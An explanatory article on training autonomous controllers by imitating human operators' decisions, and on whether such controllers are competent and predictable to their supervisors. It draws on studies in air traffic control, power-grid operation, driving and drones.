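# Training autonomous controllers on operators' decisions so that they are competent and predictable to supervisors

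## How a controller is trained on operators' decisions

An autonomous controller chooses actions for a physical process, such as which lines to switch in a power grid, how hard to run the chillers in a cooling plant or when to brake a car. One way to build one is to record the decisions of people skilled at the same job and train a program to reproduce them. Engineers call this imitation learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) explains that the method is practical because experts can often show how to do a task that they could not program. Another hope in safety-critical work is that people will find it easier to supervise a machine that decides roughly as they would.

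In air traffic control, for example, two airliners may be cruising at the same level, one flying east and the other north, on tracks that cross. Controllers in Britain must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rulebook, in *Section 5. Radar Separation*, similarly requires 5 miles for most en-route traffic, with 3 miles under listed conditions at lower levels and 10 miles at very high ones. Airliners move at up to 500 knots over the ground, according to NATS (2015), the main British air traffic provider, and at that speed an aircraft covers 5 nautical miles in only 36 seconds.

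The air traffic controller would ordinarily resolve the conflict by changing the level of one aircraft by 1,000 feet or by turning one so that it passes behind the other. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS teaches trainees to choose between such moves. Besides maintaining the minimum distance, trainees learn to give instructions that will keep the aircraft apart even if nobody issues another one.

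An operator, here the air traffic controller, is a person who does or did the controlling and whose decisions the machine learns from. "Controller" on its own always means the machine. A supervisor is a person who watches the controller and can correct, override or stop it, and may well be a former operator.

The state is the information the controller receives about the situation, such as the position, level, heading and speed of each aircraft, and perhaps the level at which each should leave the sector. If a pilot reports turbulence over the radio and the controller has no radio input, the turbulence is not part of the state, even if it strongly influenced the operator's decision. The state space is the set of all possible states. An action is anything the controller can do next, including nothing. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions.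 The probability of action *a* in state *s* is usually written π(a|s).

Training data comes in two kinds, demonstrations and historical logs. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions recorded from an operator for training. In an example from *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025), a person steers a simulated agent past obstacles with a keyboard while the computer stores each state with the key pressed. A historical log is a record kept for other reasons and later used for training. For example, the British research project Bluebird trains its AI partly on some 10 million flight paths that NATS recorded over the UK during a decade (Silicon UK, *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*).

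A person who sets out to teach can stage a rare conflict, repeat it, and discard a botched attempt, whereas a log contains only the traffic that happened to turn up. The log must also be processed to identify states and actions, since a bend in a radar track may reflect an instruction or just the flight plan. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) used radar tracks, issued clearances, and agreements between neighbouring sectors for London airspace from July to September 2019. It divided this material into about 21,000 snapshots at three-minute intervals and trained a network to predict how many clearances each aircraft would soon receive. The model estimates workload and doesn't control aircraft, but training a controller from the same log would involve the same choices about what counts as a state and when a decision took place.

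### Behavioural cloning

The most direct method is behavioural cloning, which treats the recorded decisions as a prediction exercise: given the state, name the operator's action. Suppose the records contain M pairs of a state and an action, and the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights θ. Training searches for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/M) · Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ, θ)

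Santana derives the loss from the probability that the policy would have chosen the operators' recorded actions. If the pairs are independent, that probability is a product of M terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximization into minimization. An action adds nothing to the loss if the policy gave it probability 1, and a great deal if the policy gave it a probability near zero.

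Take one pair from the crossing example, with invented numbers. Aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north, both at 34,000 feet and 450 knots. A is 45 nautical miles from the crossing point and B is 48. Left alone, they will come within about 2.1 nautical miles of each other in a little over six minutes. The operator climbed A by 1,000 feet. The half-trained network produces a score for each of four possible actions, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. The recorded action gets 0.20, so this pair contributes −log 0.20, or 1.61, to the loss. The training program then lowers each score in proportion to the probability of its action and raises the score of the action that the operator took. One such step, with a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, gives this:

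| Action | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Climb A (the operator's choice) | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Turn B to pass behind A | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Descend A | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The loss on this pair falls to 0.84. In a real network, the step changes the weights instead of the scores. All states share these weights, so the probabilities shift in similar states too. This gives the controller an answer for crossings that nobody recorded, though not necessarily a good one.

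The loss does not include the 5-nautical-mile separation rule. It depends only on the probability of the recorded action, so two policies that give that action the same probability have the same loss, even if one favours turning B, which would have been safe, and the other favours doing nothing and letting the aircraft converge. A cloned controller learns the separation rule only to the extent that the operators' choices reflect it, so designers often add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action against explicit limits.

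Operators also disagree. If 100 records of this same state contain 70 climbs and 30 turns, the loss is smallest when the policy gives the climb a probability of 0.7 and the turn 0.3. A controller that draws its actions from those probabilities will vary as the operators did, turning B in about three such cases out of ten for no reason a supervisor can see. A controller that always takes the most likely action will climb A every time, which makes it more consistent than the operators it copied. Disagreement causes a different problem for continuous actions such as headings. The usual loss for these is the squared distance between the policy's action and the operator's, which is smallest when the policy predicts the operators' average action. If half the operators turned 20 degrees left and half turned 20 degrees right, the best single prediction under this loss is to fly straight on.

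### Learning the goal, or stating it

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same records to infer what the operators were trying to achieve. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents the textbook version, in which the designer lists features of each state and action, and the algorithm searches for weights on those features that would make the operators' behaviour optimal. For the crossing aircraft, the features might be the predicted closest approach, the extra miles flown and the number of instructions. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the weights and training a policy that does well under them. An inferred goal can still apply in situations where copying the operators' moves fails. The book gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone that learned to turn right at a certain junction has no basis for choosing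 at a junction the expert never visited, whereas a robot that inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can use that preference there. However, the records are always consistent with more than one goal. An operator who climbs A may want to save B the extra miles or may have promised the next sector that B would arrive on track, and either would explain the climb. Even a goal with every weight at zero fits all the records, because under it no action is better than any other. Researchers therefore add a tie-breaking principle, such as preferring the least committal goal that is consistent with the demonstrations.

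Plain reinforcement learning does not use operators' decisions. The designer writes a numerical reward, perhaps with a large penalty for any loss of separation and a small one for each extra mile, and the controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, until it finds a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Gammelli and colleagues think this may be the better choice where trials are cheap and safe. It can also find solutions that no operator thought of, but a supervisor may find these hard to predict. If the reward includes no penalty for instructions, a string of small turns that holds the two aircraft 5.1 miles apart may score as well as a single climb, though no air traffic controller would work that way. Gammelli and colleagues also warn that a learner can exploit a badly designed reward in ways its designer never wanted. Cloning avoids both problems as long as it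 stays close to what people did.

### Where the method is in use

So far, most deployed systems do not learn from operators. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, a power grid tool, as the first AI-based decision support to enter a transmission operator's control room, but the tool generates its options by optimisation. Imitation learning in this field is still at the research stage. The European project AI4REALNET, which covers electricity, railways and air traffic, has built imitation learning agents, one of which outperformed deep reinforcement learning baselines, according to CORDIS's progress report to October 2025, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*.

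According to Carvell and colleagues, no operational system makes air traffic controllers' decisions. Of the two prototypes they tested for Project Bluebird, one follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and the other searches for good trajectories, so neither clones a human controller's decisions. Bluebird's agents failed an initial assessed trial. In an account published by CANSO, the air navigation industry's association, the project attributed the failure to processing power rather than the agents' logic. In buildings, researchers have trained heating and cooling controllers on the logged decisions of existing controllers.

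Driving is the application with the longest history. In the late 1980s, Carnegie Mellon University's ALVINN project trained a network with a single hidden layer of five units to turn camera images into steering decisions. Osa and colleagues count its drive across North America among the first successes of imitation learning. Driverless cars, delivery robots and camera drones are now in everyday service, though we cannot tell from this alone how much of a vehicle's policy came from human drivers or pilots. In robotics laboratories, researchers have used cloning and related methods to train model helicopters to perform aerobatics and robots to tie surgical knots.

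### The argument from imitation

The case for training a controller this way, where people will have to supervise it, comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. The recorded decisions were good ones.
2. The trained controller decides as the operators did, including in the states it will meet.
3. A supervisor who can foresee an operator's choice can foresee the controller's.

Therefore the controller is competent and predictable.

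The case for competence depends on the first two premises and the case for predictability on the last two, so both depend on the second. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that supervisors can foresee operators' choices.

Operators' decisions can be poor in ways that are easy to miss. Santana points out that human demonstrators overshoot, hesitate and contradict themselves, and a system that copies them faithfully inherits all of these faults. A log with no accidents is only weak evidence that the decisions in it were good. An air traffic controller can keep every pair of aircraft 5 miles apart while solving each conflict late and passing disorganized traffic to the next sector. The instructors in Carvell and colleagues' trials graded planning and coordination as well as safety.

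The second premise also fails, and a recent drone experiment gives an extreme case. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a policy cloned from an expert's flights. On 5,000 recorded frames held back from training, it picked the same basic manoeuvre as the expert 98% of the time, and the median error in its first velocity command was 0.02 metres per second. It then flew 60 missions and completed none, crashing in just over half and running out of time in the rest. To find the cause, the researchers replaced one input at a time with that of another frame. Changing the camera image or the goal moved the command by 0.01 metres per second, while changing the previous command moved it by 0.85. The expert's successive commands were nearly identical, so the policy had learned to repeat the last one, which matched the recordings closely but failed in flight. Even a policy without such a shortcut makes small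 mistakes, and these can carry it into states the operators never recorded, where further mistakes are more likely (compounding error).

One problem with the third premise is arithmetic. Suppose a supervisor correctly predicts the operator's choice in 90% of cases and the controller matches the operator in 95%. The supervisor's predictions of the controller are then guaranteed to be right in only 85% of cases, because the supervisor's errors and the controller's mismatches may all fall in different cases. If operators split between climbing A and turning B, the supervisor's accuracy in predicting the operator may be far below 90%. The guarantee also holds only for the mix of cases used to measure both figures, while the supervisor most needs predictions in unusual cases. People predict a colleague's choice by thinking through the colleague's reasons. A supervisor who looked at the drone's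 camera image and its goal could have worked out what the expert would do next, but would have learned almost nothing about the clone.

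## What competence and predictability mean, and how each is measured

The cloned drone's 98% score on recorded frames measured agreement, the share of decisions on which the controller and an operator match. Competence depends on outcomes, such as whether aircraft stay 5 miles apart or the grid keeps running, and by that standard the drone failed completely. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three limits that grid operators must always respect: no line may carry so much power that it overheats, voltage must stay within a safe range, and generation must balance load. A controller can respect all three while taking actions that no operator would have chosen, and one that has matched an operator all morning can still black out a region with a single decision.

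Agreement is easier to measure than competence because a developer can compute it from a log in minutes. To measure competence, the developer has to run the controller in a simulator or on the real plant and count the outcomes.

### A grid controller that disagreed with its teachers

*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) measures both competence and predictability for the same controller. The simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors that lines, generators and loads connect to. Moving a line from one busbar to the other reroutes current, which can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost. Every five minutes the controller can rearrange one substation or do nothing. It fails the day if line failures leave the grid unable to deliver enough power.

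The experts were two rule-based programs, not people. Neither acts until some line reaches 97% of its limit. The greedy program then simulates every possible action and takes the one that minimizes the load on the most heavily loaded line. The N-1 program is named after the engineering principle that a grid should survive the loss of any one line. It simulates each action with the loss of each line on a list in turn, and gives priority to the action after which the worst of these losses would do the least harm. Human records may well be harder to learn from, because people tire and contradict themselves.

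The researchers trained a neural network on about 196,000 of the programs' decisions. On decisions held back from training, the network chose the expert's action 76.4% of the time. They then had it run the grid, both alone and with help from simulation.

| Controller | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, random outages | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 59.80% | 46.6% | almost none |
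| Greedy program | 99.73% | 81.8% | 677 ms |
| N-1 program | 100% | 92.4% | 4,700 ms |
| Network alone | 96.27% | 86.3% | 0.6 ms |
| Network, with each action checked in simulation | 98.95% | 89.6% | 11 ms |
| Checked network, greedy program takes over at overload | 99.85% | 93.8% | 33 ms |
| Checked network, N-1 program takes over at overload | 99.97% | 95.2% | 93 ms |

(The greedy program stands in for the N-1 program while a random outage lasts.)

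The network differed from the experts it learned from on almost a quarter of the test decisions and still completed 96% of days without outages. This is partly because the agreement rate depends on which states are tested. De Jong and colleagues left out every time step below the 97% threshold, where the experts and the network both do nothing by rule. Agreement over a whole day would therefore be much higher than 76.4%.

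Many of the mismatches may also have been harmless. The network matched the expert 93% of the time when the most similar state in the data had the same expert action, but only 44% of the time when it had a different one. The researchers suspect that the experts' simulations used forecasts of supply and demand that the network never received, so the experts could choose different actions in states that gave the network similar inputs. The network's choice in these cases may have been nearly as good as the expert's.

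Other mismatches caused the controller to fail that day. The network alone failed on 3.7% of days, sometimes because of a single bad action. The simplest check targets such actions. The controller simulates the network's choice and does nothing instead if that choice would overload a line and leave the busiest line more heavily loaded than before. This check reduced failures to about 1% of days. Letting an expert program take over whenever a line was already overloaded reduced failures to 0.15% or less, using a small fraction of the computing time that the experts need on their own.

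With random outages, the combined controllers outperformed both teachers, which De Jong and colleagues didn't expect. They guess that the network's bias towards common actions tends to make it pick ones that work in many situations. If so, some of the network's departures from its teachers' choices were improvements.

### Why errors on recorded data are a poor guide to driving

Driving researchers call a test on recorded data "open-loop" and a test in which the model drives "closed-loop". Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 steering models and compared their squared error on expert driving with the share of trips they completed in a simulated town. Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation between the two measures had an absolute value of only 0.39. Of two models with similar errors, one completed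 most trips and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

Turns take up very little of a drive, so one large steering error at a junction hardly changes the average error, but it can put the car into a wall. The direction of the errors matters too. Small errors that alternate between left and right make a car weave slightly, while errors of the same size that are always to the left take it off the road.

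Codevilla and colleagues got a much stronger correlation, 0.77, when they added images from cameras angled 30 degrees to either side. These images show the road roughly as it would look from a car that had drifted off course. Agreement with the expert is apparently more informative when developers also measure it away from the expert's own path.

Models newer than those of 2018 still show this gap. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models on 269 turns in simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. Four leading models planned 86–95% of turns successfully when judged on recorded frames under a strict rule. When the same models controlled the simulated car, they passed only 9–68% of turns under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and the simulator. A replay of the human drive passed 88–100%. The recorded frames all lie on or near the human driver's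 path, so they contain few of the small deviations that a model's own driving produces. Rotating the car by only 4 degrees at the entrance to a junction made one model fail 14 of 44 turns that it had otherwise passed from every starting position.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the objection that this only discredits crude error measures. In the published results it collects, distance from the recorded path had no reliable relationship with driving score across seven models (a rank correlation of −0.36). A score based on whether each plan avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. That sample is small, and the score estimates the outcome of the next four seconds rather than agreement with the recorded path. It can also overrate a model. The one with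 the best marks for safety came only fifth at driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution.

A very poor match with recorded driving still suggests that a model will drive badly. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest error on recordings was also the worst driver. Wang and colleagues also cite Waymo research in which errors on recordings and driving failures fell together as a single model design received more data and computing power. But lower error on recordings does not always mean fewer driving failures, even within one family of models. In *Lao Siji* (2026), prolonged imitation training gave one model the lowest error on recordings in its family but also the most at-fault failures, with no measurable change in its overall driving score. Developers can use agreement with recordings to discard bad candidates, but they need to test the good ones in driving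 to choose among them.

### Defining predictability

De Jong and colleagues list "less uncertainty about the model's actions" among the benefits of imitation, but they did not measure it. Measuring it requires specifying whose uncertainty it is. The engineer who trained a controller and a supervisor two days into the job will differ in what they can predict, and either may predict well in light traffic and badly in a thunderstorm. Predictability is therefore how accurately a given supervisor can say in advance what the controller will do in a given class of states.

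An experimenter can measure this by freezing a simulator just before the controller decides. The supervisor sees the usual display and gives each possible action a probability, after which the simulator resumes and the controller acts. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the supervisor's favourite turned out to be the controller's action. Log loss also takes account of the supervisor's confidence. If *q* is the supervisor's forecast and there are N cases, it is

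−(1/N) · Σⱼ log q(aⱼ | sⱼ)

This is the loss used in behavioural cloning, except that the supervisor is now the predictor and *a* is the controller's action. A supervisor who gave the actual action a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The loss is 0.92 for one who gave it 0.4 and slightly favoured another action, and 4.61 for one who gave it 0.01 and was almost certain of another. Measured by accuracy, the forecasts of 0.4 and 0.01 are equally wrong, although the supervisor who was almost certain is more likely to react late.

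Log loss also separates two sources of unpredictability. Let π be the controller's probabilities over actions, given everything the supervisor can see. The expected loss in a state is then

−Σₐ π(a) log π(a) + Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / q(a)]

The sum on the left is the entropy of the controller's choice. It is zero if the supervisor sees enough to determine what the controller will do, and training the supervisor cannot reduce it. The sum on the right is the loss added when the supervisor has the wrong idea of the controller, which practice can reduce. A designer can lower the entropy by making the controller less random or by showing the supervisor more of its inputs.

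Supervisors' forecasting accuracy depends partly on what they are asked to forecast and when. "Turn B" is easier to forecast than "turn B 15 degrees left", and the next action is easier than the one after it. If the controller does nothing in 95% of time steps, a supervisor who always forecasts nothing will be 95% accurate, so the experimenter should compare supervisors' accuracy with that baseline. Freezing the screen for a forecast only when the controller is about to act doesn't solve the problem, because supervisors soon learn that a freeze means an action is coming.

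Supervisors also need to see the controller when it performs poorly. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports researchers' advice to evaluate algorithms together with the people who use them, across good, mediocre and poor algorithm performance.

### Legibility and other neighbours

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictability from legibility by what the observer infers. An observer who knows a robot's goal can infer how it will move, and the motion is predictable if it matches that expectation. Motion is legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it early.

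An action that makes a goal clear can differ from the one an observer expects. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups that stand close together. An observer who knows the goal expects a straight reach, but a straight reach looks much the same for either cup. A wide swing to the left reveals the goal at once, but the observer would not have expected it. To use invented numbers, suppose the start of a straight reach has a probability of 0.5 if the goal is the left cup and 0.4 if it is the right, while the swing has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the left cup a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or 56%, after the straight start and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or 91%, after the swing. The swing is better evidence that the goal is the left cup, even though it is only one-fifth as likely as the straight reach when that is the goal.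 Similarly, an automated air traffic system might turn an aircraft 30 degrees where 10 would do. The supervisor would see at once that the aircraft will pass behind the other, but would not have predicted such a sharp turn.

A consistent controller always does the same thing in the same state, but only someone who knows what it does in that state can predict it. Reliability is how dependably the controller does its job, so it is a matter of competence, and an unreliable controller can be entirely predictable. For example, a supervisor who knew that the cloned drone mostly repeated its last command, and who could see that command, would have predicted the next one very well, but the drone would still have crashed.

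Predictability is different from explainability. Explanations usually come after the action, so a supervisor can find one convincing without having predicted the action. A supervisor can also know from long experience what a controller will do without knowing why. Predictability does not guarantee acceptance either. Researchers test acceptance separately, in experiments on strategic conformance, which is the match between how a system solves problems and how its user does.

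### Four awkward controllers

A controller that never acts is perfectly predictable, because anyone can forecast its actions in any state with zero loss. In de Jong and colleagues' simulation, such a controller completes 59.8% of ordinary days and 46.6% of days with random outages, which is not competent performance. Predictability is useful only in a controller that does its job, so competence has to be measured separately. The do-nothing result is also a useful baseline for competence, because it shows how many days can be completed without any skill.

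The N-1 program, by contrast, is an excellent controller whose actions can look odd. It completed every ordinary day, but it took about twice as many actions as the greedy program (51,716 against 25,843) and more often chose an action that left the busiest line above the threshold at which it would have to act again. A supervisor who expected it to relieve the busiest line as quickly as possible would often predict its actions wrongly. The program follows fixed rules, so its actions aren't random, and a supervisor who learned that it prepares for line failures would predict them better. Few supervisors could predict them very well, though, because the program itself needs almost five seconds of simulation to choose an action.

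A controller can also sample from the operators' mix of choices. In the crossing example, operators climbed aircraft A in 70% of cases and turned aircraft B in 30%, and a controller that reproduces these proportions makes the same mix of choices as they do over a month. Even a supervisor who knows the proportions can predict its action correctly only 70% of the time, with an expected log loss of 0.61. A supervisor who is 95% sure of the climb has an expected loss of 0.93. The controller and a randomly chosen operator would agree on only 58% of occasions (0.7² + 0.3²). Training on the full mix of operators' choices, known as soft labels, preserves information about their disagreement, and the controller can still avoid this randomness by always taking the most common action.

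The last controller is easy to predict in routine work and hard to predict in emergencies. If 1% of states are emergencies, and supervisors predict the controller correctly in 98% of routine states and 40% of emergencies, their overall accuracy is 97.4%. That looks excellent, but it hides their poor accuracy in the cases where they might have to step in. The definition therefore refers to a class of states, and experimenters should report accuracy in emergencies separately, even if they have to stage scenarios to get enough of them.

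### Surprises on the flight deck

Airline pilots have faced this last problem for decades. *Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) reviewed research on pilots and other operators who were surprised by what highly automated systems did. Pilots wondered what the system was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. The surprises tended to come when the automation changed its behaviour without an immediate command from the crew, with little sign that it had done so, and in circumstances the crew only partly understood. Pilots who managed the system well on a normal flight could struggle when something unusual happened at a busy moment.

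People often mispredict an automated system because of its modes, settings that change what the same input does. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, while the autopilot was in a mode in which those digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. On this account, the autopilot behaved consistently, and someone who had noticed the mode could have predicted the descent. The problem was the crew's mistaken understanding of the system, which a display that made the mode more obvious might have corrected.

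A cloned network may behave differently in busy and quiet traffic because the operators it was trained on did. Unlike cockpit modes, these behaviours have no names, and no display shows when the network's behaviour changes, so the supervisor has to learn about the change from experience.

### How people learn where a system errs

A supervisor deciding when to intervene may only need to predict whether the controller is about to make a mistake, not exactly what it will do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) studies how people learn to predict this. It uses "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong, and "mental model" for a person's idea of where that division lies.

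Their participants, recruited online, watched objects on a simulated assembly line while an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or sound. Participants could accept the label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer for no reward. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. At these rates, accepting a label earns money on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time in cases of that kind.

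In one version, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. One participant lost money on a small red circle and began to reject small red ones. She then lost money on blue ones, learned to reject those, and made another mistake on a red one before she settled on the correct rule. She made most of her mistakes before round 45. On average, participants moved closer to the best possible play over the rounds.

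Simple patterns of error were easier to learn. Participants earned less when Marvin failed on two unrelated kinds of object instead of one, and when the objects had more features to keep track of. Random errors made learning hardest. Participants still improved, but more slowly, when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects in the pattern and was always right elsewhere. When Marvin also failed on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, the share of participants who made the best choice stayed near 50%. Low pay may partly explain this, because accepting outside the pattern now earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so participants lost little by being too cautious.

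Bansal and colleagues conclude that two systems with the same accuracy can produce different results when people work with them. Their evidence is limited because each condition had 25 participants. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, so the results describe the better learners. In addition, a professional supervisor can judge many of a controller's actions directly, which Marvin's users could not do.

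The result about randomness is still a bad sign for clones like de Jong and colleagues' network, whose mistakes clustered where expert actions differed between similar states. A supervisor who also cannot tell those states apart will see a controller that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong in what looks like the same situation. A later paper by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argues that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

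### When a better version makes the team worse

An update can make what people have learned about a system out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also from 2019, Bansal and colleagues used the same game to test the effect of replacing an AI that participants were used to with a more accurate one. If the new version made errors where the old one had been right, the team could perform worse even though the AI had improved. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

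An invented example at Marvin's rates shows how this happens. The old version is right in 80 of 100 cases. A participant who has learned its error boundary accepts those 80, rejects the other 20, and earns $3.20. The new version fixes 15 of the 20 old errors but introduces 10 new ones, so it is right in 85 cases and its compatibility is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. The participant still accepts the label in the same 80 cases, of which 70 are now right and 10 wrong, and earns $2.80 − $1.60, or $1.20. Earnings fall by more than 60% even though accuracy rises by five points. A participant who fully relearned the boundary would earn $3.40, only 20 cents more than before the update.

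Developers can train for compatibility by adding a loss penalty for errors in cases the old version got right. This may reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the strength of the penalty. Developers face this choice each time they retrain a controller on operators' logs, because the new version can match more of the operators' decisions overall and still fail in situations where supervisors have stopped checking.

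*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) draws on Bansal and colleagues' research to argue that teams do recover after an update as users revise their mental models, but that the time this takes is dangerous. For a medical system or a grid, a few weeks of misplaced trust could be enough for a serious accident. Users may also fail to notice that they need to relearn anything. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites Pareek and colleagues, who found that merely telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure.

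It is unclear how far any of this carries over to professional supervisors, partly because researchers measure mental models in so many ways. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies that tried to elicit mental models, found the concept fragmented and the methods diverse. Forecasting tests would at least give comparable numbers. Before each update, an operator of a grid or an airspace sector could run one on both the current and the updated controller, with the supervisors who will be on shift when the update goes live.

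## Whether supervisors accept a controller that decides as they do

According to the third premise, a supervisor who can foresee an operator's choice can foresee the controller's. The closest experiments come from air traffic control. They tested whether air traffic controllers accept advice that matches their own way of solving a conflict, which is slightly different from whether they can foresee it. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines its title phrase as the degree to which a decision aid's apparent problem-solving style matches the operator's, and calls closely matching advice "conformal".

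Two decisions can match even when the reasoning behind them differs. Two people may turn the same aircraft for different reasons, or apply the same rule and choose different turns. Westin expects an operator who sees a familiar solution to assume familiar reasoning behind it. That assumption is usually fair for a colleague but may be wrong for a clone, as it was for the drone that merely repeated its last command.

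### Advice copied from the person receiving it

MUFASA, a European research project, tested the best case for imitation, a machine that copies one person perfectly. No such machine existed, so Hilburn, Westin and Borst simulated one with recordings, in a study that forms a chapter of Westin's thesis. Sixteen professional air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. The researchers spent two weeks turning these solutions into scripted advice. The participants then saw the same traffic again, rotated on the screen and with renamed exit points, and an aid presented as automated proposed a solution to each conflict. Half of the proposals replayed the participant's own earlier solution, and half replayed a colleague's solution that was also safe but used a different aircraft or manoeuvre. Participants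 had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal, and none of them recognized the replays.

The researchers also varied the amount of traffic, from as few as 3 aircraft in the sector to as many as 14.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 74.6% | 57.0% |
| Agreement rating (standard deviations from the mean) | +0.23 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
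| Time to respond | 4.9 s | 5.9 s | 5.1 s | 5.7 s |

Participants accepted their own solutions about a third more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more, and responded a second sooner. But they rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. Westin's thesis gives 64 rejections out of 256 replays, or 25%, while TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a web page about the follow-up project, gives 61, or 23.8%. The higher count fits the published total of 337 acceptances among 512 proposals.

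Heavy traffic raised acceptance by almost as much as matching the participant's own solution did. The researchers suspect that people under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. Time pressure does not help people foresee what a machine will do, so higher acceptance alone is poor evidence of predictability. People also accepted more than half of the solutions that the researchers had picked to differ from the participants' own. Participants knew from their instructions that every proposal would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and many evidently accepted advice that was good enough.

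In one condition, the advice took effect after 15 seconds unless the participant vetoed it, and in the other it lapsed unless the participant accepted it. The first came closer to supervising an autonomous controller, but the researchers found no difference between the two and pooled the results. Participants usually answered within five or six seconds, so the advice rarely took effect or lapsed by default.

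### Why people rejected their own solutions

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a 2015 follow-up by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, considered three possible causes of the rejections: people may solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they may distrust advice from a machine, or the display may not have shown them why the advice made sense. The participants were 14 Swedish air traffic controllers, nine of them trainees.

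To test consistency, the researchers gave everyone the same conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. Two aircraft, A and B, approached each other at right angles, and participants could change headings and speeds but not levels. Whether a person counted as consistent depended on how the researchers compared the four solutions:

- **By instruction.** Six people always dealt with the same single aircraft, and seven always turned an aircraft to the right. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.
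- **By number of aircraft.** Four people always divided the manoeuvre between both aircraft.
- **By the resulting geometry.** Seven people always ended up with A passing behind B, and one with B passing behind A.
- **By the role of the aircraft instructed first.** Seven people always sent it behind the other aircraft and four always sent it in front. Three did each twice.

All five experienced participants were consistent by the last measure, although they disagreed with one another about whether to go behind or in front. Westin's thesis, which pooled these data with MUFASA's, also found that air traffic controllers were consistent in their broad approach but not in the direction of a turn or its size in degrees. Someone who knows a colleague well might therefore predict that one aircraft will pass behind the other but be wrong about which aircraft turns and how far, details a supervisor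 needs in order to check the next instruction.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants how they would prefer to solve this conflict. Nobody chose to put A behind B, although seven of them had done so every time, and four chose to put B behind A. The participants' answers therefore predicted their own behaviour poorly. This question was the closest any of these experiments came to asking for a forecast, though a stated preference is not quite the same thing. The result casts doubt on the assumption that supervisors can foresee what an operator would do.

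The test for bias against machines was too small to show anything. The five experienced participants received 20 proposals, some labelled as an air traffic controller's and some as a machine's, and accepted 19. A technical fault also lost part of one person's data. In the questionnaires, two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. On a sliding scale, participants also leaned 19% towards the "human" advice as more like their own solutions, even though the solutions were identical under both labels. So similarity ratings, which researchers often use to check for a match, depend partly on what people believe about the source.

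The nine trainees tested two displays, one showing which headings were free of conflict at an aircraft's current speed and the other showing this for all its possible speeds at once. Participants said the second display made the reasoning behind the advice much easier to understand, but they accepted the same amount of advice with both. They accepted 77.8% of conformal advice and 66.7% of other advice, a difference of only two acceptances among 36 proposals, which was not statistically significant.

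Westin and colleagues concluded that individual variability could explain the rejections in MUFASA. They also acknowledged that MUFASA may have used the wrong definition of consistency, so that some "conformal" advice copied features of a solution that the person who produced it did not care about.

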